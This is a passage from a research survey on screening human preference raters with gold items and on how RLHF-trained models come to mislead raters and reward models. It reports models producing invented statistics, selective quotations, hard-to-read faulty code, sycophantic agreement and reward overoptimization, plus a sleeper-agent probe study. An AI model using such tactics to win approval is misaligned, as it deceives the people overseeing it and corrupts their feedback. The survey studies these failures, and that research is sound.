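If the threshold θ were fixed, the chance of wrongly failing a rater well above it would fall exponentially as the number of gold items, n, grew. But a more precise test also lets her put in less effort and aim just above the threshold with less risk of failing. To keep her at the level of effort it wants, the company has to raise the threshold close to that level. The chance that she fails anyway then falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 10 gold items to 100 cuts it by a factor of about 4.5.

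Liu and colleagues draw two criteria for gold items from this theory. A gold item's correct answer should be certain, because otherwise the company can't tell a thoughtful choice from a random one. The item should also have the same format as the ordinary items and come from the same distribution, because a rater who can recognize gold items can save her effort for those.

To find items with certain answers, they use a reward model. If it gives the first response in a pair a probability p of being preferred, the pair's certainty is

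c = 2 |p − ½|,

which is 0 for an even split and 1 for complete confidence. The company ranks its unrated pairs by c and takes the top n, and human experts can then check the selection. Liu and colleagues tested this on six preference datasets. On most of them, the reward model agreed with the recorded preference in over 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs.

The two criteria conflict. The most certain pairs have the same format as the others, but they are not a fair sample of them. This matters even if the company cares only about effort, as the second version of Liu and colleagues' rater model makes clear. Instead of either judging properly or tossing a coin, the rater in this version picks the better response with probability

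σ(θd),

where σ is the logistic function and d is the difference in quality between the two responses. Take an item that a fully committed rater (θ = 1) gets right 99.99% of the time. A rater with half the commitment still gets it right 99% of the time, and one with a quarter of it 91%. On an item that the fully committed rater gets right 90% of the time, the half-committed one manages only 75%. So under this version, the most certain items catch people who barely try, but they hardly distinguish moderate effort from full effort.

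### How disputable items drop out

Insisting on gold items with clear answers makes sense, because it would be unfair to drop a rater over an item on which reasonable people disagree. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the prompt asks for the history of the bed and both responses are competent summaries. A rater's choice between them reveals very little about her effort.

Google's patent filing *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units* describes how to automate the selection of gold items. The system collects several workers' answers to an item, typically about three, and the item becomes a candidate for the gold set if enough of them agree. In one version, they must all agree. The system also tracks answers to existing gold items and removes an item as too subjective if its answers diverge too much.

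This works well for matters of taste. But raters also disagree about items that have a right answer when a persuasive wrong answer convinces some of them. The system can't distinguish these two cases using agreement alone.

The rater from the earlier worked example shows how large the effect could be. She approves 5% of plain errors, 20% of assertive ones and 80% of tailored ones. Suppose three raters like her judge each wrong answer independently, and it enters the gold set only if all three agree.

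| Wrong answer | Enters the gold set marked wrong | Enters the gold set marked right | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 86% | 0.01% | 14% |
| Assertive | 51% | 0.8% | 48% |
| Tailored | 0.8% | 51% | 48% |

At the start, one in 200 of the policy's wrong answers is tailored. Among the wrong answers correctly labeled wrong in the gold set, only about one in 20,000 is tailored. Far more of the tailored errors in the gold set are labeled right than wrong, and a rater who correctly marks one of these mislabeled answers as wrong loses a point.

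If f(s) is again the rater's approval rate for style s, this filter multiplies the style's share by (1 − f(s))³, while training multiplies it by exp(βf(s)). Styles with high approval rates therefore become rarer in the gold set and more common in the policy's outputs.

Google's system has a safeguard against wrong keys. It also estimates how likely the most common answer is to be correct from the workers' accuracy, which it can take from earlier gold items. If three workers have each scored 90% on gold and agree on a question with two options, the estimated probability that their answer is correct is about 99.9%. This calculation assumes that they are also 90% accurate on this item and that their mistakes are independent, and a persuasive wrong answer undermines both assumptions.

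Experts with time to check the facts would avoid most wrong answer keys, but they wouldn't prevent the other loss if the developer kept removing items that divide raters.

Ranking by certainty probably has a similar effect. A reward model learns from raters' judgments, so if a persuasive wrong answer convinces about half of them, the model should give the pair a probability near 50% and a low rank. If the wrong answer convinces almost everyone, the pair could rank near the top with the wrong answer marked as correct, unless an expert catches it. Liu and colleagues didn't test their method on pairs like these.

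Benchmark designers filter items similarly. *BenchPreS* (2026) tests whether language models apply a user's remembered preferences only where they are appropriate. Three annotators labeled each case, and the designers kept only cases on which all three agreed, to avoid borderline judgments. This makes a model's errors easier to interpret, but a developer who reused such items to screen raters would learn little about how they handle borderline cases.

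A gold item can still be hard. Its correct answer can be beyond dispute for an expert who has an hour, even if the item fools a rater who has three minutes. This makes adversarial gold items possible, but a developer won't find them by looking for agreement among ordinary raters.

### Evidence from harder and contested items

A few studies report how raters who passed simple checks did on harder judgments. *Play Favorites* (2025), by researchers at Amazon Web Services, asked people to score AI models' answers on six qualities, such as helpfulness and conciseness. For attention checks, the researchers reversed the word order in each sentence of an answer, deleted up to a third of its characters, or attached it to the wrong prompt. They removed anyone who failed repeatedly. In the final data, average accuracy on the checks was over 97%.

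Expert annotators also scored a subset of the answers, three times each. The researchers counted an ordinary rater's score as accurate if it fell between the experts' lowest and highest scores. On average, 91% of scores met this standard, with a low of 84% for helpfulness. The raters did well by this standard, but a range of expert scores is easier to match than a single right answer.

The two groups' average scores were only weakly correlated, at 0.33. For conciseness, 95% of scores fell within the experts' range, but the correlation was only 0.12. Conciseness scores were very unevenly distributed, so a rater could count as accurate by giving nearly every answer the most common score. This also tends to lower the correlation, so 0.12 doesn't prove that the raters judged conciseness badly. These figures are for the whole group, so they don't show whether the raters who did best on the attention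 checks were also closest to the experts.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) had people label German TikTok comments by whether they mentioned immigrants and whether they portrayed immigrants negatively. Its attention checks told annotators which answers to select. One candidate passed these checks but hardly agreed with the others about negative portrayal. Her average κ was 0.13, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers excluded her, but the checks couldn't show whether she had judged badly or had a sincere but unusual view of what counts as negative.

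Ghafouri and colleagues found contradictory ratings even among people who passed attention checks. Across all raters, 16.7% of paired harm scores for prompts with equivalent meanings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. Less consistent raters also tended to give lower harm scores, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average score. A developer could average out random errors by adding more raters, but this wouldn't remove a shared tendency toward leniency, which is also the sort of weakness a policy can exploit.

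None of these studies used outputs that a policy had learned to make persuasive, and apparently no other published study of gold items has. The studies do suggest that raters can pass a simple check and still show poor or unusual judgment, even on ordinary material.

### How many gold items are enough

The best-known rule of thumb is to use about as many gold items as the square root of the number of items each worker answers. It comes from Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, who studied numerical estimates such as prices. In their simplest model, a worker's answer is the true value plus a personal bias plus random noise with variance σ². The developer estimates each worker's bias from k gold items and subtracts it from her other answers. If r workers answer each ordinary item, the expected squared error of their combined answer is

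(σ²/r)(1 + 1/k).

Increasing k, the number of gold items each worker answers, shrinks 1/k and improves the bias estimates. But when each worker answers a fixed total of ℓ items, more gold items leave fewer answers for the ordinary items, so r falls. The best k is roughly √ℓ, or about 10 gold items when each worker answers 100 items. If workers also differ in how noisy they are, the best k rises to roughly √(3ℓ).

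The rule is meant to give the best combined answers for a fixed amount of work, not to decide whether to keep a particular rater. Ten items are too few for that decision. A rater whose true accuracy is 90% will score 100% on ten items about a third of the time, and 80% or less about a quarter of the time. The standard error of her score is 9.5 percentage points with ten items and 3 with 100. Liu and colleagues, who ran the Prolific experiment, recommend between a few tens and a hundred gold items, partly because raters can learn to recognize a small set.

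Gold items can reveal a bias that all the raters share, which comparing raters with each other can't do. In one of the datasets that Liu, Steyvers and Ihler used, 155 students guessed the prices of 80 household products, and all of them tended to guess too low. The students' bias was visible only because the actual prices were known. A gold set loses this advantage if its answer key comes from the raters' consensus.

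The correction works because the gold items and the ordinary items are alike. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler picked their gold items at random from the same pool of products. Suppose instead that something about the ordinary items shifts every worker's bias by a further amount d. The expected squared error is then

(σ²/r)(1 + 1/k) + d².

The developer can reduce the first term by adding gold items and workers, but neither changes d². A policy that learns to give answers that appeal to raters in general is likely to produce a shared shift like this.

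### How developers screen preference raters

AI developers have published little about how they choose the people who supply preference data. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' disclosures, discusses the paper on Meta's Llama 2 model, which describes testing the people who produced supervised fine-tuning data on reading comprehension, writing and grading responses. The survey couldn't establish whether preference raters took the same tests, and found nothing on the subject in follow-up work.

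*PLLuM* (2025), a paper on a family of Polish language models, describes a screening test close to a conventional gold set. New annotators rate and rank 100 samples that already have expert labels, and only those who agree with the experts often enough go on to real work. With 100 samples the score should be reasonably precise, and using expert labels avoids the problem of taking answer keys from consensus. How much the score reveals about resistance to optimized persuasion depends on which wrong answers the samples include.

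Other projects use simpler checks. *PlaylistEval* (2026), which tests AI judges of video, had people compare pairs of answers. The researchers required raters to have a good record on Mechanical Turk, made 10% of the items trivial questions, and discarded all the ratings of anyone who failed. This is a sensible way to exclude people who aren't reading, and the researchers needed little more because they were using the ratings to validate a benchmark, not to train a policy.

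Annotators for the large preference dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) completed ten training tasks, and the researchers removed anyone who failed the tests two or more times. During the main collection, annotators also had to explain their choice in writing for 28% of their annotations. Auditors reviewed these explanations, and the researchers removed people who repeatedly gave poor ones or seemed to be using AI to write them.

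Written explanations can show why a rater approved something, which a gold score can't. The rater who approved the fabricated evidence about open-access journals wrote that the "statement and statistics" indicated a correct answer. An auditor who read this would know what had persuaded her. But the reason is also specific and relevant, and an auditor grading explanations for quality might well accept it without checking whether the statistics were real.

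## Experiments with human raters facing persuasive or optimized answers

Raters are less likely to notice that an answer is wrong when it sounds confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is Not Gold Standard*, varied the tone of AI models' answers with instructions that the raters couldn't see, such as to be cautious and uncertain or to be authoritative and persuasive. Raters marked factual errors and were asked to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers then checked 50 to 60 answers in each tone themselves.

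| Tone of the answers | Raters marked as factually wrong | Researchers found factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters thought the assertive answers were the most accurate and the cautious ones the least, the reverse of what Hosking and colleagues found. Even if every answer the raters marked was wrong, they caught only about 9% of the wrong assertive answers, compared with 57% of the wrong cautious ones. These percentages are rough because the researchers' own figures come from small samples, with roughly 14 wrong assertive answers and six wrong cautious ones. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may be why they contained fewer errors.

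These raters were attentive by the usual standard. In another experiment in the same paper, Hosking and colleagues mixed in answers written for a different prompt, and raters scored them below the other answer in the pair over 97% of the time. The researchers didn't match the two experiments rater by rater, so the people who missed the factual errors may also have been worse at noticing mismatched answers. But with a pass rate that high, few raters can have failed the easy check.

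Overall quality and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 in a separate group's ratings. A policy trained on such ratings would probably learn to sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got similar quality scores. They treat this as preliminary evidence, because the models also differed in other ways.

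In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to seek a user's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a mistaken belief. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, they prompted a model to agree convincingly, sampled 4,096 responses and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowd workers without internet access then chose between this response and one that explained the mistake.

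This is a lot of optimization pressure. Keeping the best of N samples produces a divergence from the original model of at most

log N − (N − 1)/N

nats, which is about 7.3 for N = 4,096. In the earlier worked example, the rater approved 71% of wrong answers at a divergence of only 4.3 nats. Yet the workers tended to prefer the correct response, though less reliably on the misconceptions that an AI model rated as more likely to be true. The two cases aren't strictly comparable, because a reward model selected the responses and these workers' own approval played no part. The workers also had a good correction in front of them. A rater who judges one answer at a time has to think of the objection herself.

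Ordinary rating data contains a weaker form of the same preference. Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the features of 15,000 pairs of responses from an Anthropic preference dataset, then tested which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%.

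### People paid to be right

More recent experiments use stronger models and reward people for accuracy. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025; not the team that studied gold items on Prolific) ran an online quiz in which 888 people each answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. Some quiz takers worked alone. The rest chatted with a persuader, either another participant paid to persuade or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. They warned quiz takers that their partner's input might not be helpful.

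People working alone got 70.2% of questions right. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when a human argued for the wrong answer and to 55.1% when Claude did. Guessing would score 50%, so Claude removed about three quarters of the quiz takers' advantage over guessing. When arguing for the right answer, Claude raised accuracy to 82.4%, compared with 78.0% for human persuaders. In a follow-up with a partly different set of questions, DeepSeek v3 cut accuracy from 75.3% to 57.8% when it argued for the wrong answer.

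Quiz takers varied widely in how well they resisted misleading arguments. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 18 points when they worked alone and 31 points on the questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Much of this variation is chance, because each person faced only about five misleading arguments. Correcting for chance reduces these standard deviations to roughly 11 and 23 points. So people seem to differ more in their resistance to a misleading argument than in their knowledge of the answers. If so, knowing which raters are resistant would be valuable, and a developer who picks raters at random is taking a larger risk than the raters' unassisted scores suggest.

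This experiment comes close to showing whether ordinary accuracy predicts resistance to persuasion, but each participant either worked alone or faced a persuader, so nobody has a score for both. Asking participants unassisted questions before the chat would have given a first estimate of how well one predicts the other.

Quiz takers also became harder for Claude to mislead. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, the share who followed it fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while the share who followed human persuaders did not fall. People who stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it were less likely to follow Claude afterwards. This conflicts with the style model's assumption that a rater's weaknesses stay fixed. But people learn this way only when they notice that an argument is wrong. The quiz takers also knew they had the same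 partner throughout, whereas a rater whose queue mixes outputs from several models may not be able to tell which ones to distrust.

Claude persuaded people in a way that resembles the effect of tone that Hosking and colleagues found. Liu, Salvi and colleagues measured several features of the chats and tested which could explain Claude's advantage over human persuaders. The clearest explanation was Claude's use of extreme words such as "completely" and "totally," which accounted for about 1.5 percentage points of that advantage. They caution that these words may stand in for another feature they didn't measure.

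An answer's persuasiveness may depend more on how much information it contains than on its tone. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI models and people argue for policy positions in text chats. The models changed people's attitudes by 4.6 points more, on a 100-point scale, than elite debaters did. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Raters with limited time may face a similar problem with a long answer full of specific claims, because each claim takes time to check.

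Hackenburg and colleagues also report that AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. This suggests that knowledge gives a little protection against whatever makes AI more persuasive than people. But most policy questions have no agreed right answer, so the experiment can't show whether knowledgeable people are better at rejecting false claims.

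In both studies, researchers instructed the models to persuade. A policy trained with RLHF gets no such instruction and may never learn to persuade as well as a model that does. But training can find what persuades a particular group of raters, which prompting may miss.

### Raters before and after RLHF

Wen and colleagues' experiment is the most relevant because it measured raters' errors on a model's outputs before and after RLHF. Their reading task used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Groups of three to five people had settled the correct answers without time limits. For each question, Wen and colleagues kept only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. Their programming task used APPS, a set of coding problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted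 as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

The reading model was trained twice, each time with a different reward model. One was specific to the task and imitated people's judgments of arguments about reading passages, while the other was general and learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests. Before any optimization against the raters, this reward correlated with their verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as raters correlated with each other (0.63), while the program's actual correctness correlated with their verdicts at only 0.49.

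The 35 reading raters were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes per answer and earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. They could consult the passage, but reading it in full would take about 15 minutes, so they had to search it for the relevant parts. The 10 programming raters were computing or electronics students with Python experience. They had ten minutes per program, could run it on their own tests, and earned up to $9 for a correct verdict. No rater knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

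The reading raters had passed the ten-item trial round described earlier, which Wen and colleagues used much like a short gold set. The programming raters also had a ten-item trial, but it was closer to an attention check, because it cut 20 people to 10 mainly by removing those who cheated with ChatGPT or wrote careless tests.

| Task and reward | Overall error rate, before → after | False-approval rate, before → after | Raters whose error rate rose |
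|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 71% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 76% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 90% |

Raters approved the trained models' outputs more often overall, by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points (in table order), although the outputs were barely more likely to be correct.

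Wen and colleagues calculated the false-approval rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Otherwise, the rate could have risen because training fixed the easy questions and left errors on the hard ones. Since the questions are the same, the rise must come from how the model argued for its wrong answers or wrote its wrong programs. Each rate comes from roughly 100 wrong outputs, so the rises of 18 to 24 points have standard errors of about 7 points.

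On the reading task, a rater who tossed a coin would approve half of the wrong answers. The raters approved slightly fewer than half before training and clearly more than half afterwards. The earlier model, in which raters either judge properly or toss a coin, can't explain a rate above half.

The figures before training weaken the result as evidence about good raters, because people who had passed the trial round still approved 41–47% of the untrained model's wrong answers. A developer who required 90% accuracy on a long gold set would have rejected most of these raters, unless the gold items were much easier. The experiment shows that raters who met a modest standard did considerably worse on optimized answers, but not how raters with excellent scores would have done.

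Wen and colleagues also asked raters how confident they were. On the reading task, the model's training led raters to label more wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence. On the programming task, most of the increase was at 75% confidence. The payments on the programming task make the confidence ratings hard to interpret. At 100% confidence, a correct verdict earned $9 and a wrong one $1. At 75%, they earned $4 and $2. A rater who was only 60% sure could therefore expect $5.80 for reporting 100% and $3.20 for reporting 75%, so overstating confidence paid more. Wen and colleagues warn readers not to treat the ratings as true probabilities.

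As a control, they also trained models with correctness itself as the reward and had people judge the outputs on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the false-approval rate rose much less than it did with the imperfect rewards. So most of the problem seems to come from the imperfect rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself. But on the reading task, the smaller increase is partly due to the model's weak explanations. Training didn't reward the model for arguing well, so raters often chose "unsure," which counted as not approving.

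### What changed in the answers

Besides introducing invented statistics, as in the answer about open-access journals, training made the reading model better at choosing real quotations. Asked whether beings called Belphins in a story were robots or an alien race, the model wrongly chose the alien race both before and after training. A rater objected that the first version's quotation didn't support the answer. The trained version quoted other lines from the story, and the rater wrote that it "provides the evidence needed."

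This example is a problem for the argument that carefulness is a general trait. A careful rater who looks up a quotation will find out if it's invented, but if it's real and selective, looking it up will reassure her. To catch the selective quotation, she has to look for evidence on the other side, which is a different habit and takes longer. A gold set with planted false quotations would test only whether she looks quotations up.

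The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. Before training, some of the model's arguments defended one option and then the other, and raters caught these easily. After training, the arguments stuck to one answer. They still contained reasoning errors, particularly about causes, but these were subtler.

After training, the wrong programs were harder to read because they had fewer helper functions, which divide a program into named parts, and more complicated control flow. Raters who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their own tests. In one case, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the problem's full test set, and raters could find the fault because the program was clearly structured. The program written after training passed 26.8% of the full test set, but the rater approved it because it passed every test the rater wrote.

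### A detector with an excellent score

Wen and colleagues also tested whether software could detect the misleading programs. They used a probe, a small classifier whose input is a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues had tested such a probe on a "sleeper agent," a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that it had a 99.3% chance of giving a randomly chosen flawed program a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound one, compared with 50% for random guessing.

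A similar probe did little better than chance on the programs from the RLHF-trained model, even though Wen and colleagues had modified it to improve its performance and tried many settings. One plausible reason is that the sleeper agent had learned two distinct behaviors, one with the trigger and one without, which left a clear trace in its activations. The RLHF-trained model may not have learned two separate behaviors. It wrote the kind of programs that tended to earn approval, some of which were wrong.

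The probe scored almost perfectly on errors that people planted but had almost no ability to find errors that training produced. This argument predicts a similar failure for raters. The result shows that at least one kind of checker can do much better on planted errors than on errors from training, but it isn't direct evidence about raters, who read the output and don't see activations.

### The dispute over the training setup

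Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that the training setup left the reading model few alternatives to misleading answers. They found that the reward models did not receive the passage during training, so a false quotation could score as well as a real one. The policy received only the first 482 tokens, less than a tenth of an average passage and usually too little to answer the question. When they re-ran the original code, the trained model nearly always chose the same letter, A or B, regardless of the question. It could still raise its reward by producing more convincing arguments for that letter.

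They then fixed the version with the general reward model by giving the full passage to both the reward model and the policy, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and having the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose to about 70% during training. When they tried the new model and prompts with the old truncated passages, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, and they define reward hacking as that fall. So the original result depended on the model or the prompts as well as on the missing text.

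By that definition, a policy whose arguments become more convincing while its accuracy stays flat isn't reward hacking, though it would still be optimized persuasion. A policy with 70% accuracy also still answers 30% of questions wrong. Correct answers may replace persuasive errors when the policy can find them, as in the counter-case described earlier, but a rater's false-approval rate on the remaining errors could rise or fall. Chandna and colleagues collected no new human ratings, so they couldn't measure that rate. They also didn't test the task-specific reward model and looked only briefly at the programming task, where the original code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

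In the original results, correctness improved when Wen and colleagues used it as the reward, which seems at odds with the idea that the policy couldn't learn to be right. If that run used the same shortened passages, the policy must have learned something from them or from clues in the wording of the options. The result suggests that the choice of reward made some difference even with so much text missing, but it doesn't show that the setup was realistic.

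In a reply published alongside the critique, the original team say they intended the flaws in the reward models. They describe the study as a model organism, meaning an example of a failure built deliberately so that researchers can examine it. They hid the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They also say that truncation is common in widely used training software, though they accept that leading AI companies may have the resources for longer inputs. They stress that they never rewarded the model for deceiving people or gave it examples of deception.

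The reply is reasonable about intent, but it doesn't address the main objection. The paper presents its setup as standard RLHF without mentioning the missing passages, which a reader would want to know about before concluding that ordinary training produces misleading models. Removing the passage to imitate a hurried rater is also extreme, since the actual raters could search it. The critics are probably right that the experiment exaggerates how much RLHF teaches a well-designed system to mislead.

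*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides further evidence that training on approval makes misleading language more common. It compares a model's responses in marketplace conversations before and after RLHF. Training raised the share of responses that got the top satisfaction rating to over 80%, a 48% increase. It also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). But a satisfaction rating doesn't show whether the evaluator took a wrong answer for a right one, so these results can't replace the false-approval rates that Wen and colleagues measured.

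The human results matter more to the claim about gold sets than the training setup does. Raters who had the passage in front of them and money at stake approved wrong answers more often after optimization than before. The human study appears to have no published replication as of late 2026, so these conclusions still depend on 45 raters and on models that are several years old.

### Whether the better raters fell less

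Wen and colleagues compared each rater's error rate before and after training, so they have at least part of the data needed to learn whether gold-set accuracy predicts resistance. But the paper gives only the share of raters who got worse, and no individual scores from the trial round or the main experiment. About a quarter of the reading raters did not get worse, which may be because they were the most accurate people in the trial or because they were lucky.

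Individual raters' scores would be worth publishing, but they probably couldn't settle the question. Wen and colleagues tested 250 outputs from each of the two trained reading models, and about half were wrong. If one rater judged each output, each of the 35 raters saw only about seven wrong answers from these models. The trial round had only ten items.

Scores from so few items are noisy, which can hide a real correlation. Suppose that raters' true accuracy on trial items averages 70% and their true false-approval rate on optimized answers averages 68%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points across raters. Suppose also that the correlation between the two is −0.6, so more accurate raters are considerably harder to fool. With ten trial items and seven wrong answers per rater, the expected correlation between the measured scores is only about −0.17. With 35 raters, its standard error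 is also about 0.17, so the result would be hard to distinguish from no relationship. The real data would be even less informative, because removing the least accurate people after the trial narrowed the range of scores.

In the programming data, each rater judged more outputs, but there were only ten raters, and the trial hadn't selected them mainly on accuracy.

A suitable experiment wouldn't need to be very large. Under the same assumptions, if each of 35 raters judged about 90 gold items and 90 wrong answers from a trained policy, the expected correlation between raters' measured scores on the two sets would be about −0.48, which the experiment would usually detect. At three minutes per judgment, each rater would work for about nine hours.

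## Fixed test scores and optimization in automated raters

Researchers can run an experiment with automated raters that has not been done with human ones. They can score a reward model or an AI judge on a fixed test, train a policy against that rater, and repeat this with a dozen others. Each rater also stays the same throughout unless somebody retrains it. In one recent study, training a single policy took at least 1.2 million scored outputs. A person who spent three minutes scoring each output would need about 30 years of full-time work.

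Most of these studies treat the verdicts of a second, stronger model as correct. Researchers usually call this model the "gold" reward model or "gold-standard" judge, but it is unrelated to gold items, so "reference judge" is a less confusing name.

### A score that rises while quality falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project as the reference judge. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models as proxies for it, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, while the reference judge's score rose at first and then fell.

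They found simple formulas for the reference judge's score. Let d be the square root of the policy's divergence from the starting model. If optimization means drawing n responses and keeping the one that the proxy scores highest (best-of-n), the gain in the reference judge's score is

d(α − βd),

and with reinforcement learning it is

d(α − β log d).

Here α reflects how much real improvement comes early on, and β reflects how strongly the proxy's errors count later. Larger proxies had a smaller β. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, so a developer who optimizes to four times the divergence at the peak loses everything that optimization gained. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still held at n = 60,000.

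Random errors in the proxy (regressional Goodhart) can't explain the fall, because independent, normally distributed noise would shrink the real gain without reversing it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, where, as in the style model, optimization moves the policy's outputs away from the kind the proxy was trained on.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" held back a tenth of its labeled pairs to measure each proxy's loss, which is how far the proxy's predicted probabilities were from the labels. Its hypothesis was that two proxies with the same loss would be equally robust to optimization, whether the loss came from a large model with little data or a small model with a lot, and its results weakly supported this. That counts against the claim that gold-set accuracy may not predict resistance to optimization, because a test with no optimized outputs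 still carried some information about how a rater would fare under optimization. But the conditions were favorable, since the held-back pairs came from the same source as the training pairs and the proxies all belonged to one family of models.

The amount of rating data also limits how far a policy can usefully go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that in a simple model the real gain is at most

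σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true quality among responses, and p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term comes from the fact that M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M responses, and the best of a large number of normal draws improves very slowly as the number grows. If p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this ceiling by only 38%. The model is harsh in one respect, since nothing learned about one response helps to judge another. But when Aouad and colleagues trained real reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter reference judge, a curve of this shape explained 97–99% of the variation in performance. So collecting more ratings from good raters does let a developer optimize further, but not by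 much.

### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts the trained policy

Benchmarks for reward models resemble gold sets. Each is a fixed collection of prompts with better and worse responses, and a reward model's accuracy is the share it ranks correctly. Several teams have checked whether this accuracy predicts the quality of a policy trained with the reward model.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made ten reward models from the same base model by flipping different shares of the training labels. (This is not the team that tested human raters before and after RLHF.) Each model served in turn as the reference judge, with the other nine as proxies. For each pairing, the researchers measured the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark. They then optimized a policy against the proxy and calculated its improvement as a share of what optimizing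 directly for the reference judge would have achieved.

The rank correlation between accuracy and improvement was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Wen, Lou and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems harsh given these numbers. The spread around the trend supports their view better, since proxies with similar accuracy often led to quite different policies. Under PPO, the most accurate proxy did about as well as if it had always produced the second-best policy of the nine.

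These correlations may also make accuracy look like a better guide than it is. The ten reward models differed only in how many of their training labels were wrong, so they probably differed more in overall quality than in the kinds of mistake they made. If some had been good at catching ordinary errors but bad at catching persuasive ones, like rater A in the earlier example, accuracy would have been a worse guide.

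In fact, if random noise were a proxy's only fault, its accuracy would say exactly how much of each gain in its score was real. With normally distributed quality and noise, a proxy with accuracy a has a real share of

cos²(π(1 − a)),

which is about 90% for an accuracy of 90% and only 50% for an accuracy of 75%. Wen, Lou and colleagues compared their results with this relationship, which they had solved numerically, and found outliers. With one reference judge, the true score hardly fell however hard they optimized. With another, it fell for nearly every proxy, including some with similar accuracy.

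They also varied the benchmark to see what made it a better predictor. Test pairs of a very good and a middling response worked best for PPO, while pairs of middling and poor responses worked better for best-of-n. This makes sense if PPO pushes the policy further, because the proxy then mostly has to distinguish excellent outputs from decent ones. Rewriting the test prompts so they no longer matched the training prompts weakened the correlation under PPO.

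When Wen, Lou and colleagues took all the test responses from the model they were about to optimize, the correlation for PPO rose only slightly, from 0.61 to 0.65, and the correlation for best-of-n fell from 0.75 to 0.64. This result may not count against the idea that test items should resemble the policy's outputs, because the responses came from the model before optimization. A test built from the model's outputs after optimization would have been more relevant.

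*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest success for a fixed benchmark. It has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. The study also used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 candidate answers on tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with performance on these tests. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports a similar pattern for code and mathematics.

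The benchmark was much less useful for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 of the reward models. Reward models with the lowest benchmark scores tended to produce worse policies, but among otherwise suitable reward models, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Policies did significantly worse when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy or was trained on different prompts, even though some of these reward models had among the highest benchmark scores. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good score is necessary but not sufficient for RLHF.

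This experiment provides less evidence about heavy optimization than it seems to. For each reward model, Malik and colleagues reported the best version of the policy found at any point in training, across a variety of settings. This is a reasonable way to measure how useful a reward model can be, but it mostly hides overoptimization, because a policy that improved and then got worse is scored at its peak.

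Best-of-n is probably easier to predict than reinforcement learning because it stays closer to the starting model. Choosing the best of 16 answers produces a divergence of at most 1.8 nats, and the starting model wrote every answer. Reinforcement learning can make rare outputs common and then build on them.

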